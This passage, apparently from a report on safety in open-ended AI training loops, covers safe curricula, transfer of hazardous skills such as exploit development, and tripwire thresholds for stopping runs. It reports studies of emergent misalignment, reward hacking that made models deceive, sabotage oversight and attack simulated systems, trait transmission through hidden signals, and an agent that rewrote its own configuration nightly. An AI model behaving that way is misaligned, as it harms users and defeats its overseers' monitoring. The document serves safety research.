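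$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \max(0,\ C_l - D).$$

With a budget of 0.5, three episodes with expected costs of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.1 give a regret of 1.0 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2. The third episode is under budget, but this doesn't offset the overruns in the other two.

### Resets that work like training wheels

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) proposed an automatic teacher that rescues the learner. The teacher has a fixed set of resets, each with its own trigger states. When the learner enters a trigger state, the reset moves it somewhere safe. Training penalises the learner for exceeding a limit on rescues, so that it doesn't come to depend on them.

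If the learner can't reach a dangerous state without first passing through a trigger state, it can't fail during training, however badly it behaves. The teacher therefore only has to decide which reset to use at each stage, and doesn't need to know how to do the task. It learns which resets to use by trying schedules on a series of learners and comparing their final performance.

One test used a 10-by-10 grid where the learner had to reach a goal without stepping on dangerous squares. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. After training without a teacher, learners reached the goal in 77% of attempts, but each had failed about 3,100 times during training. Learners trained with the learned schedule reached the goal in 96% of attempts and never failed during training.

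Learners that were always sent back to the start never learned to reach the goal. Learners that were sent back only one step reached it 83% to 85% of the time, but they got used to being reset, which no longer happened after training. The learned schedule began with the one-step reset and later switched to sending learners back to the start.

The other test was Lunar Lander, a game in which the learner lands a spacecraft on a pad surrounded by rough ground that it can't sense. The craft was reset when it left a funnel-shaped region above the pad. This funnel could be narrow or wide.

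| Resets during training | Successful landings after training | Failures during training, per learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow funnel | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel | 81.4% | 3.4 |
| Learned schedule (narrow, then wide) | 88.4% | 1.6 |

The learned schedule cut training failures by a factor of nearly 800 with little loss of skill. But the finished learners were no safer, failing in 10.5% of landings compared with 7.9% for learners trained without resets.

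The training failure counts also exclude failures from the trials used to score each schedule, in which the teacher ran the finished learners without any resets. To find the Lunar Lander schedule, the teacher tried 14 schedules on ten learners each, or 140 learners in total. A team training one large model couldn't repeat its training that many times, although it might be able to develop a schedule on learners that need less compute. The Lunar Lander schedule also worked for learners with noisy sensors, which had about 3 training failures each, compared with about 1,650 without resets.

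For a software agent, a reset might mean intercepting a destructive command and restoring the virtual machine. This works only if somebody has identified which states should trigger the reset and the harm is reversible. Restoring the machine can't recall a message that the agent has already sent to an outside server.

### Varied behaviours with a safety penalty

In those tests, people chose the task. *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, studies a setting closer to an open-ended loop, in which a robot has no task and must develop a varied set of behaviours, called skills.

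The algorithm gives the robot a random code $z$ that influences its behaviour. A second network predicts the code from how the scene changes, and the robot earns more reward when the code is easier to predict. This encourages recognisably different behaviours for different codes. The version in the experiments also favours large movements, which makes it harder to keep the robot within safety limits, because throwing a box off a table is both a large movement and easy to recognise.

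A third network, the safety critic, estimates the chance that an action will lead to an unsafe state, giving less weight to states further in the future. Training then maximises

$$Q_{\text{skill}} - \lambda\,(Q_{\text{safe}} - \epsilon),$$

where $Q_{\text{skill}}$ is the expected reward for recognisable behaviour, $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the critic's estimate (a higher value means more danger) and $\epsilon$ is the limit. As in the delivery example, $\lambda$ adjusts during training.

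The experiments used a simulated two-armed robot with a box on a table. Kim and colleagues named five unsafe conditions:

- a joint beyond 95% of its physical limit
- a joint turning faster than 10 radians per second
- a contact force of 100 newtons or more
- a hand moving faster than 2 metres per second
- the box leaving the robot's reach

An episode counted as safe only if none of these occurred. The researchers then had the robot perform random behaviours in sequence for longer than it had practised. The share of safe episodes declined gradually but stayed above 90%. They also had a second controller combine the behaviours to move the box to a target position, turn it to a target orientation, or do both. Behaviours learned without the critic were unsafe in nearly every episode. Those learned with it were safer, led to faster learning, and outperformed constrained reinforcement learning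 from scratch. Kim and colleagues suggest that the safety limits helped by leaving fewer actions to search.

With 16,000 simulations running in parallel, a 90% safety rate would still mean 1,600 unsafe episodes in each batch. The critic also learns what is unsafe from states the robot has reached, so the robot has to make mistakes before the critic can steer it away from them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a live network.

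The list of unsafe conditions is another weakness, because it covers only what its designers thought of. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, make this criticism and replace the list with human judgment. A person compares pairs of recordings, a model learns a reward from those choices, and training adds it to the reward for variety:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{human}} + r_{\text{variety}}.$$

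In a simulated room with four hazardous areas, the resulting behaviours avoided the hazards and still covered the safe areas well. Most of the experiments used a known reward function in place of the person, and the number of comparisons was usually unlimited.

This approach can respond to a danger that nobody listed, but it does not enforce a fixed safety limit. With $\alpha = 2$, a behaviour that scores −1 for safety and +3 for variety still earns +1. Hussonnois and colleagues also describe an initial phase with $\alpha = 0$, because a person can learn little from comparing an untrained robot's aimless movements. Nothing discourages unsafe behaviour during that phase.

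### How ordinary curricula lead learners into danger

The methods described so far change what happens within a task. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that controls which tasks the learner gets, without changing the tasks' rules, so it is the most directly relevant to task generators.

A maze experiment shows how existing curriculum methods fail. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and must reach goals along the top, with a hazardous area between. A safe corridor runs up the right-hand side. CURROT, an earlier method, starts with nearby goals and moves them towards the top as the learner improves. It chooses goals based only on reward, so it moves them straight across the hazard.

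A learner loses 1 point for every step before it reaches the goal. Suppose one goal is 10 steps away inside the hazard, and another is 18 steps away along the corridor. Ignoring discounting, the learner scores −10 on the first and −18 on the second, so a reward-based curriculum selects the goal inside the hazard. Even a well-designed constrained learner must then either enter the hazard and exceed its cost budget or stay outside and fail to reach the goal.

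Several of the other baselines choose tasks by estimating how learnable they are, as open-ended loops do. GoalGAN picks goals of intermediate difficulty, ALP-GMM picks tasks on which the learner's performance is changing fastest, and PLR picks tasks where the learner's reward predictions are least accurate. In the maze, violations rose very quickly under ALP-GMM and PLR, and somewhat less quickly under GoalGAN. All three also failed on the final goals. PLR was at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed for tasks that vary continuously, but none of the three methods considers safety violations when choosing tasks.

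An ordinary curriculum can be worse for safety than no curriculum. Learners that practised only on the final maze goals had the lowest violation regret, although they didn't learn to reach those goals reliably.

### Putting safe tasks first

Koprulu and colleagues' own method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), has three phases:

1. It favours tasks on which the learner currently incurs little cost, even if it earns little reward.
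2. Once the typical cost is below a threshold, it favours tasks on which the learner does well.
3. Once the typical reward is high enough, it moves the tasks towards the final ones, aiming to include only tasks on which the learner is both safe and successful.

Throughout, the next set of tasks must stay close to those that the method currently counts as successful. If $V_r(x)$ and $V_c(x)$ are the learner's estimated total reward and cost on task $x$, every task in the new set must satisfy

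$$V_r(x) \geq \zeta \quad\text{and}\quad V_c(x) \leq \tilde D,$$

where $\zeta$ and $\tilde D$ are the reward and cost thresholds. Both estimates change as the learner does. A task can therefore be too dangerous early in the run and acceptable later, which a fixed safety label would not allow.

The main tests used the maze and two Safety-Gymnasium environments, one in which a simulated car drives to a goal and one in which a robot pushes a box to a goal. Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with five published curriculum methods, two versions of CURROT that they had modified to consider cost, and training without a curriculum. Every method used the same constrained learning algorithm and a cost budget of zero. They ran each method ten times in the maze and five times in each of the other two environments.

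| Method | Final performance | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| SCG | No cost and the highest typical success rate in all three environments | Lowest among methods that matched its final performance |
| CURROT | No cost and 100% success in the maze, less successful elsewhere | High in the maze |
| CURROT with cost subtracted from reward | Highest typical success in the maze, but some runs failed | Similar to SCG or lower in the maze |
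| CURROT with only a cost limit | Unreliable success | Similar to SCG or lower in the maze |
| No curriculum | Unreliable success | Lowest in the maze, among the highest elsewhere |

Koprulu and colleagues show most of these results as plots over a handful of runs, so the rankings are more informative than the exact gaps. The table also shows that violations alone are a poor measure, because a learner that barely moves commits few of them. SCG's achievement is combining few violations with reliable success.

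In the box-pushing environment, removing the initial safety phase left several finished learners unsafe, and removing the first two phases produced the most violations. Tightening the task filter by lowering its cost threshold from 1 to 0.5 also made several finished learners unsafe, though it reduced violations in some runs. A stricter filter doesn't necessarily produce a safer learner, perhaps because it removes practice the learner needs near the hazards.

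SCG doesn't guarantee any limit on violations. It has to let the learner try tasks to find out how unsafe they are, and if the starting tasks are all unsafe, it may need several rounds to find safe ones. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) instead combines constrained learning with a sequence of environments that each differ only slightly from the last, which makes it easier for the learner to carry over what it knows. The paper also extends the method to automate the sequence.

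### Would this work for generated tasks?

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. Its curriculum starts with loose constraints and gradually tightens them to match those in deployment. The goal is to shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so early violations are harmless and only make responses longer. If the constraint instead limited attacks on other computers, a loose start would permit the most harm when the learner was least reliable. SCG's order, with safety first, seems better suited to that case.

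The cost signal is harder to supply for generated tasks. In the maze, a program can check whether the learner is in the hazardous area. When a language model writes each environment, it would have to write the cost function too. It could easily get that function wrong, just as both the reward and the success test in the OMNI-EPIC cube task measured the wrong distance. A safety judge could supply the costs instead, but the learner would incur no cost for violations the judge missed, and training could push it towards them.

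SCG's tasks also differ only in the goal's two coordinates and how close the learner must get to the goal. The method relies on distances between tasks to move gradually from safe tasks to the final ones. When tasks are written as program code, a small edit can change the hazard completely, which also undermines cautious hazard estimates in diversity search.

Solving these problems would limit only the harm done during practice. The learner in the earlier example, which practises breaking into simulated servers, would never violate a safety limit that counted only contact with outside machines. SCG might even help it learn the skill, because the method is designed to make learners succeed at the final tasks with few accidents in training.

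Designers could try to treat the dangerous ability itself as the cost, by testing saved copies of the learner for it and limiting their scores. But the algorithms here add up costs from individual steps, whereas an ability builds up over many episodes and appears on tasks outside the curriculum. A reset can put a robot back on its feet, but it leaves the learner's weights unchanged. Designers would have to restore an earlier copy of the learner to undo an ability, losing everything useful it had learned since.

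## Why can harmless tasks still teach a hazardous skill?

A learner can pick up a hazardous skill from harmless tasks because practice on one task can improve performance on another. This could happen even if the loop's task filter caught every hazardous task and never rejected a harmless one, so a more accurate safety judge wouldn't solve the problem.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

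1. A task filter limits only which tasks the learner practises.
2. Through transfer, practice on some tasks can raise the learner's performance on tasks it has never practised.
3. Whether the learner has an unsafe skill depends on its test score, however it came by that score.

Even a perfect filter therefore puts no upper limit on hazardous ability. The first and third premises are true by definition. The second is a claim about how learners behave, so the strength of the argument depends on how much skills transfer between tasks.

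Let $s_0$ be the starting copy's score on a test for a hazardous ability, $\tau$ the threshold, and $g_x$ the gain on that test from training on task $x$. With a baseline of zero, the filter is sufficient if

$$s_0 + \sum_{x\ \text{admitted}} g_x < \tau .$$

Suppose the learner's hazardous skill starts at 0.1, the unsafe threshold is 0.5, and the filter admits 100,000 tasks. An average gain of 0.000004 per task is enough to reach the threshold. This example is simplified, since real gains depend on the order of the tasks and don't simply add up. But no test could detect such a small gain from a single task, so a reviewer could correctly judge every task harmless on its own while the full run produced an unsafe skill.

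The filter is enough only if the starting model is below the threshold and the total transfer from all admitted tasks is too small to bring it up to that threshold. Both conditions must hold for every dangerous ability, including those nobody has thought to test.

If any task that raises the hazardous score counts as hazardous, a perfect filter would reject all such tasks. But it would have to predict how each task will change the learner, which nobody can do. It might also have to reject much of what the loop is for. If ordinary programming practice makes a model better at breaking into computers, the filter would have to limit that practice.

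Transfer could produce a hazardous skill in several ways. A general ability, such as reading code closely, can be used for both harmless and harmful tasks. The learner can combine parts of a hazardous skill that it learned separately. It can also acquire a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way) on some tasks and carry it over to others.

### From code puzzles to mathematics

Absolute Zero is a clear example of transfer inside an open-ended loop, although the ability that improved, mathematics, is harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested two of their 7-billion-parameter models on six mathematics benchmarks before and after training on code puzzles. The general Qwen model's average score rose by 10.9 points, from 27.5 to 38.4, and the Coder model's rose by 15.2 points, from 23.9 to 39.1. They compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for models that other teams had trained on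 curated code data.

That comparison overstates the difference. Four of the six comparison models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics, and their scores changed by between −3.5 and +0.4 points. The other two started from the Coder model, as did the model that gained 15.2 points, and they gained 3.6 and 4.6 points.

Even so, 15.2 points is a large gain in a subject the loop wasn't training. If mathematics had been the forbidden skill, a filter for mathematics problems would have rejected little.

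Transfer varied widely between models. The Coder model with 3 billion parameters gained 7.7 points in mathematics, while the one with 14 billion gained 22.8. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.4 points, from a very low starting score of 3.4. Results from a small model may therefore underestimate how much a larger one would gain from the same kind of practice.

### Hacking ability without hacking practice

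The best evidence that hazardous abilities transfer comes from computer security, and from ordinary model development rather than open-ended loops. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of that model. One test was to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

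According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute the ability to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say that the same improvements made the model much better at fixing vulnerabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found the model more capable than earlier ones, and able to carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Those tests confirm the ability, but only Anthropic is in a position to know where it came from.

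Two later models, Opus 4.8 and its successor Opus 5, come closer to a test of filtering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both with Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model for security work, in tests run with the models' safeguards turned off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
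|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: targets where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench (flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine): complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks): challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

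Leaving out cyber tasks didn't stop cyber ability from growing between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the growth to Opus 5's greater general capability.

Opus 5 was worse than Mythos 5 at developing exploits, but the gap doesn't show how much cyber practice would have helped Opus 5, because the two models may differ in many other ways. The gap also depends on the test. The AI Security Institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once the models had access to the network.

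Anthropic's policy did not keep all security material out of Opus 5's training. The model learned from public internet text, which contains a great deal about computer security, and its ordinary coding tasks may have included finding bugs that were also security flaws. The comparison still shows that a developer can avoid a whole subject in task-based training and see the model's ability in it rise sharply.

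But general training doesn't make every model dangerous. Anthropic also attributes any cyber skill Claude Sonnet 5 has to its general capabilities, yet Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and solved only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. If Anthropic's explanation is right, designers should worry more about transfer as the learner becomes more capable.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

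Some hazardous skills consist of parts that are each harmless to practise. Suppose an attack has three parts, and the learner has practised each one separately until it succeeds 90% of the time. If success on one part doesn't affect success on the others, the learner completes the whole attack with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73,$$

even though it has never attempted the attack before. The next table shows how the result depends on the number of parts and the learner's reliability on each.

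| Success rate on each part | Three-part attack | Ten-part attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

A long attack can seem beyond the learner's ability until late in a run. If an attack has ten parts that must all succeed, a learner that is 50% reliable on each part almost never completes it, but one that is 90% reliable on each completes it about a third of the time.

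ExploitBench, which divides building an exploit into 16 milestones, shows a similar pattern. When the testers prompted the models to keep trying, Opus 4.8 reached 5.56 milestones on average and Opus 5 reached 10.14. The average less than doubled, but the number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. Unlike the stages in the calculation, the milestones aren't independent, because later ones build on earlier ones, but a complete exploit still requires success at every stage.

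The calculation also assumes that the learner recognises which parts it needs and puts them in the right order. If it can't, its success rate could be close to zero. But a learner that can check its work may do better than the table shows. If it can try each part three times and tell when it has succeeded, its success rate per part rises from 90% to 99.9%, and it completes the three-part attack 99.7% of the time.

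Current models can do some of this combining. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ability was Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview. The model could turn flaws into exploit primitives (limited footholds, such as the power to overwrite part of a program's memory) and join them into a complete attack. One of its browser exploits chained four vulnerabilities.

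Filtering can still help when one essential part of an attack has no harmless use. If the learner succeeds at each of two parts 90% of the time but at the third only 10% of the time, it completes the attack in about 8% of attempts. The filter needs to block only that third part, as long as the learner can't get it from other tasks, its original training or a tool.

### Dispositions that spread

Dispositions aren't unsafe skills, but they matter here because they affect whether a learner uses its dangerous abilities.

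*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model trained to write insecure code then behaved badly in ways unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It goes further than the loss of refusals after self-training, because the model can produce harmful ideas in reply to innocent questions.

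In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with several other kinds of bad training data. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. A copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Only training on incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and it did so in every subject.

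A safety filter that looked for dangerous subjects would probably let through a question about brake pads. It would also have no basis for rejecting the incorrect answer unless it could check facts about cars. In these experiments, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. That may be partly because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

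Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments is more relevant to open-ended loops because it also used reinforcement learning. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, for giving wrong answers, and found that misalignment increased during training. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini trained without safety data. This is a concern for loops like Absolute Zero, which start from models that haven't had safety training.

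The researchers also looked for a cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. This suggests that bad training data can activate a general character that the model had already learned to represent from earlier text, which would explain why training on a narrow task affects behavior so widely.

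### Cheating that generalises

A loop that rewards the wrong behaviour probably does so by accident, as in OMNI-EPIC's faulty cube task. Learning to exploit such a mistake is called reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues also studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, where the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. In Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty environments, described earlier, the trained model went further and tried to attack other systems in simulations. Both results suggest that a task with a harmless subject can still be harmful if its reward is wrong.

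A filter that checks whether the reward matches the description may therefore do more to prevent bad dispositions than one that looks for dangerous topics. It may not have to catch every fault, because when Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones.

Correct data might still make a model misaligned if a misaligned model produced it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

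A misaligned task generator might affect its learner in the same way, and inspecting the tasks would not reveal it. But the second model in that experiment learned to imitate the numbers directly. In most open-ended loops, the learner is rewarded for its own attempts instead of copying the generator's text, so the risk may be smaller.

### How strong is the evidence on dispositions?

Emergent misalignment doesn't always occur. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-source models and found it consistently in only two, both with over 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to show more of it. The models mastered the training task before they became misaligned, so stopping early prevented misalignment in most cases and preserved over 90% of their task performance.

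Early stopping is harder to apply to an open-ended loop, which is supposed to keep going. The loop could stop training on each task or type of task once the learner has mastered it. Loops that reward intermediate difficulty already tend to do this, but nobody seems to have tested whether it prevents misalignment.

The damage can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code. After they trained it on 200 harmless examples, it no longer showed misalignment in their tests. When they trained models on human-written data instead of generated errors, the models became broadly misaligned only if they were slightly incoherent after training or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

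Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. It also says that the standard measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, and that researchers still don't know why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. Designers have enough evidence to justify testing for changes in disposition, but not enough to predict how much change a particular curriculum will cause.

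### Knowledge that filtering can keep out

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from pretraining, the stage where a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a series of filters, some based on simple rules and others trained classifiers, to remove documents with information related to biological threats. For safety, the researchers studied "proxy" knowledge, which stands in for the most dangerous information. They report that filtering gives a model safeguards that resist later tampering, which matters when anyone can download the weights and retrain them.

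Removing documents from the training data works better for facts than for general skills. A model can't easily work out the result of an unpublished laboratory experiment by reasoning, so removing the documents that report it may keep the model from knowing it. But a model can often rediscover a programming technique by practising on other programs.

The result applies to a model trained from scratch on filtered text. Most language-model loops begin with a model that is already trained, and filtering new tasks can't remove what it already knows. A learner with a search engine, as in *Dr. Zero*, could also look up facts that the filter kept out of its training.

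Training on one skill sometimes does little for another. The code-trained models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained almost nothing in mathematics, and some got worse. Zhao and colleagues also report that models trained on mathematics data improved by only 2 points on average in coding. A task filter could limit a skill if transfer to it were this weak, but the Absolute Zero results show that designers can't assume this in advance.

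### Does self-play create abilities or bring them out?

Some of this apparent transfer may come from abilities the model already had but rarely used successfully. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) investigated this by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, for Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

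With a few attempts, the self-play models did better than their starting models. With many attempts, the starting models did slightly better, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mainly helped the models solve more often the problems that the starting models could already sometimes solve.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. It has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. If training raises its success rate to 50% per attempt, that greatly helps someone who makes only one attempt, but someone who makes 500 was already almost certain to succeed.

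Chae and colleagues also found that the models' outputs became less varied during training, as one would expect if training concentrates on answers the model can already produce. The final mathematics scores fit this explanation too. The Absolute Zero models ended at 38.4 and 39.1, close to the 37.0 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached with different training.

Chae and colleagues go further and argue mathematically that self-play can't produce solutions to which the starting model gives zero probability. That rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability. If an answer would take a billion years of sampling to find, the model doesn't already have the ability to produce it in any useful sense. The experiments cover only one system and two fairly small models, and Chae and colleagues suggest that a well-designed curriculum might bring out new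 capabilities.

A filter is more likely to work against a hazardous ability that self-play creates than against one the starting model already has. Many kinds of harmless practice might make an existing ability more reliable, but designers can look for it before the run by giving the starting model many attempts at each test. Those tests won't find an ability that self-play creates later, but a filter could prevent it by removing practice the learner needs to develop it.

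Training that only brings out an ability a model already has can still make the model much more dangerous. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts may be enough for an attacker who can test exploits privately, but an attacker who would be caught after one failure needs a model that usually succeeds the first time. Self-play could make a model that reliable without teaching it anything new.

The Mythos Preview results don't settle the question. Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's hacking ability to general improvements but don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. Mythos Preview is also a different model from Opus 4.6, so the rise from two successes to 181 doesn't show what further training would have done to Opus 4.6.

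### Which skills can a filter hold back?

Task filtering is most likely to work for skills that need something the learner can get only from the rejected tasks.

| Type of skill | Can a task filter plausibly hold it back? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Using rare facts, such as unpublished laboratory results | Yes, if the starting model and its tools don't supply them | The learner can't easily work them out |
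| Handling a particular device, such as picking a real lock with a robot hand | Often | The learner may need long practice with realistic forces |
| An attack with one part that has no harmless use | Sometimes | Weakness in one part limits the whole |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Probably not for long in a capable programming model | Ordinary programming practice improves the same abilities |
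| Planning a long series of actions towards a harmful goal | No | Harmless projects need the same planning |

The first and fourth rows have the most direct evidence, which comes from *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's models. The other rows are inferences from how the skills work.

Where filtering is unlikely to work, developers can try to reduce the ability itself. According to ITPro, Anthropic said it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but that doesn't show how much the experiment contributed. Reducing the ability is difficult for the same reason filtering is. A model that can no longer recognise a security flaw will also be worse at fixing one.

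## When should a training run be stopped?

Harmless tasks can teach a hazardous skill, so designers also need to test the learner during training and stop the run if the skill gets too strong. A tripwire is a test result that triggers a response, with both chosen in advance. Because the test measures the learner directly, it can detect a hazardous skill whether the learner got it from a task the filter missed or through transfer from harmless tasks.

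### The parts of a tripwire

Designers have to settle four things before the run starts:

- the measure, for example the share of hacking exercises that a saved copy of the learner completes
- the threshold, which is the score that triggers the response
- the testing interval, meaning how much training happens between tests
- the committed response, including who carries it out and how quickly

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies say when and how often to test, call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, and set conditions for halting development. But they require a developer to halt only if its safeguards can't manage the risk, so somebody still has to judge the safeguards after seeing the test scores. The policies also describe capability levels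 in words, which somebody has to turn into scores. If a training loop runs unattended, people have to make both decisions before it starts.

The interval between tests needs particular care in a run with no fixed end. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. If tests come only at each doubling, the gaps between them keep growing. With tests at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, for example, the last gap is as long as all the training before it.

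### Why safety judgments expire

A passing score applies only to the copy that the testers examined. Sheth and colleagues formalize this in their condition for a failed safety certificate, described earlier, in which one artifact can be within the risk limit while a later one exceeds it. In a training loop, each saved copy of the learner is such an artifact. The novelty condition makes the problem worse, because some later copies will always be harder to predict from what the testers knew when they ran the test.

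Sheth and colleagues give a parallel condition for alignment, replacing expected harm with expected misalignment with human values. A run may therefore need separate tripwires for the learner's capabilities and its tendencies.

In one reported case, nobody checked on an agent often enough. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer, and it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour drifted for two weeks before anyone noticed.

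The formal condition shows that a judgment can fail, but not when. To work out a date, designers have to assume a limit on how fast the ability grows. If the learner scores $s$ at step $t$, the unacceptable score is $U$, and the ability grows by at most $g$ per step, the judgment holds until step

$$t + \frac{U - s}{g}.$$

Suppose a score of 60% is unacceptable and ability can grow by at most 2 points every 100 steps. If a copy scores 30%, the run can continue for another 1,500 steps, or 500 if the copy scores 50%. Sheth and colleagues suggest budgets that limit how much successive artifacts can change, which might make growth more predictable. However, transfer gives some reason to doubt that small changes in the tasks mean small changes in the learner's abilities.

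### Where to put the threshold

The threshold has to be well below the unacceptable score because the learner keeps improving between tests and while people respond. If tests come every $I$ steps and the team takes $R$ steps to act on a result, the threshold should be no higher than

$$U - g\,(I + R).$$

Suppose the learner is tested every 500 steps and stopping the run takes another 250. Its ability can grow by 15 points in those 750 steps, so the tripwire should be set at 45% or lower to keep ability from passing 60%. In the worst case, the learner scores just under 45% on one test, so training continues. It reaches almost 55% by the next test, which triggers the stop, and almost 60% by the time the run ends.

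This calculation assumes that the test gives the learner's true ability. With 100 test items, a learner whose true success rate is 45% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.05,$$

or 5 points, so its score could easily be 10 points too low. To allow for that, designers should put the threshold at about 35%.

A low threshold causes false alarms. A learner with a true success rate of 30% would score 35% or more by luck in about one test in six. Designers can safely set a higher threshold if they use more items, test more often, or pause training until the results come in.

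| Test items | Steps between tests | Steps to respond | Growth before the run stops | Allowance for sampling error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 250 | 15 points | 10 points | 35% |
| 400 | 500 | 250 | 15 points | 5 points | 40% |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | 10 points | 10 points | 40% |
| 100 | 100 | 250 | 7 points | 10 points | 43% |
| 400 | 100 | 0 | 2 points | 5 points | 53% |

More frequent testing causes fewer false alarms here because the threshold is higher. A learner at 30% has about a 2% chance of reaching 43% in at least one of five tests with fresh items, compared with a 16% chance of reaching 35% in a single test. Frequent testing is practical for small models. When Shao and colleagues reran Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero loop, they tested the models every 10 steps.

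The growth rate is the hardest number to estimate. Two scores from 100 items each can differ by up to 14 points by chance. If the learner's true gain between tests is 10 points, the measured gain could be anywhere from −4 to 24. Designers would do better to fit a trend to many tests, or to use the fastest growth they have seen in earlier runs. If ability can grow by 4 points per 100 steps instead of 2, the threshold in the first row falls from 35% to about 21%.

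Testing can also happen in stages. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers of less advanced models, starts with quick preliminary tests and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds separately from those for hazardous capabilities. A loop could run a quick test every 100 steps and the full test only after the model's score on the quick test reached a lower threshold. The quick test would have to detect the same ability as the full test, or the full test might never run.

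### What can spoil the reading

The calculation so far leaves out weak elicitation. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that people on the internet will get more out of a model after release than any team of testers can, so developers should build a margin into their thresholds. If other people could get 10 more points out of the learner than the testers do, the threshold should drop from 35% to 25%. A starting model that scored 27% would then exceed the threshold before the loop had taught it anything.

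A tripwire should measure what the saved copy can do with the fewest restrictions anyone might give it. OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2026, when it reported Astra's results on developing exploits using the access planned for vetted defenders rather than the default configuration, which has tighter safeguards.

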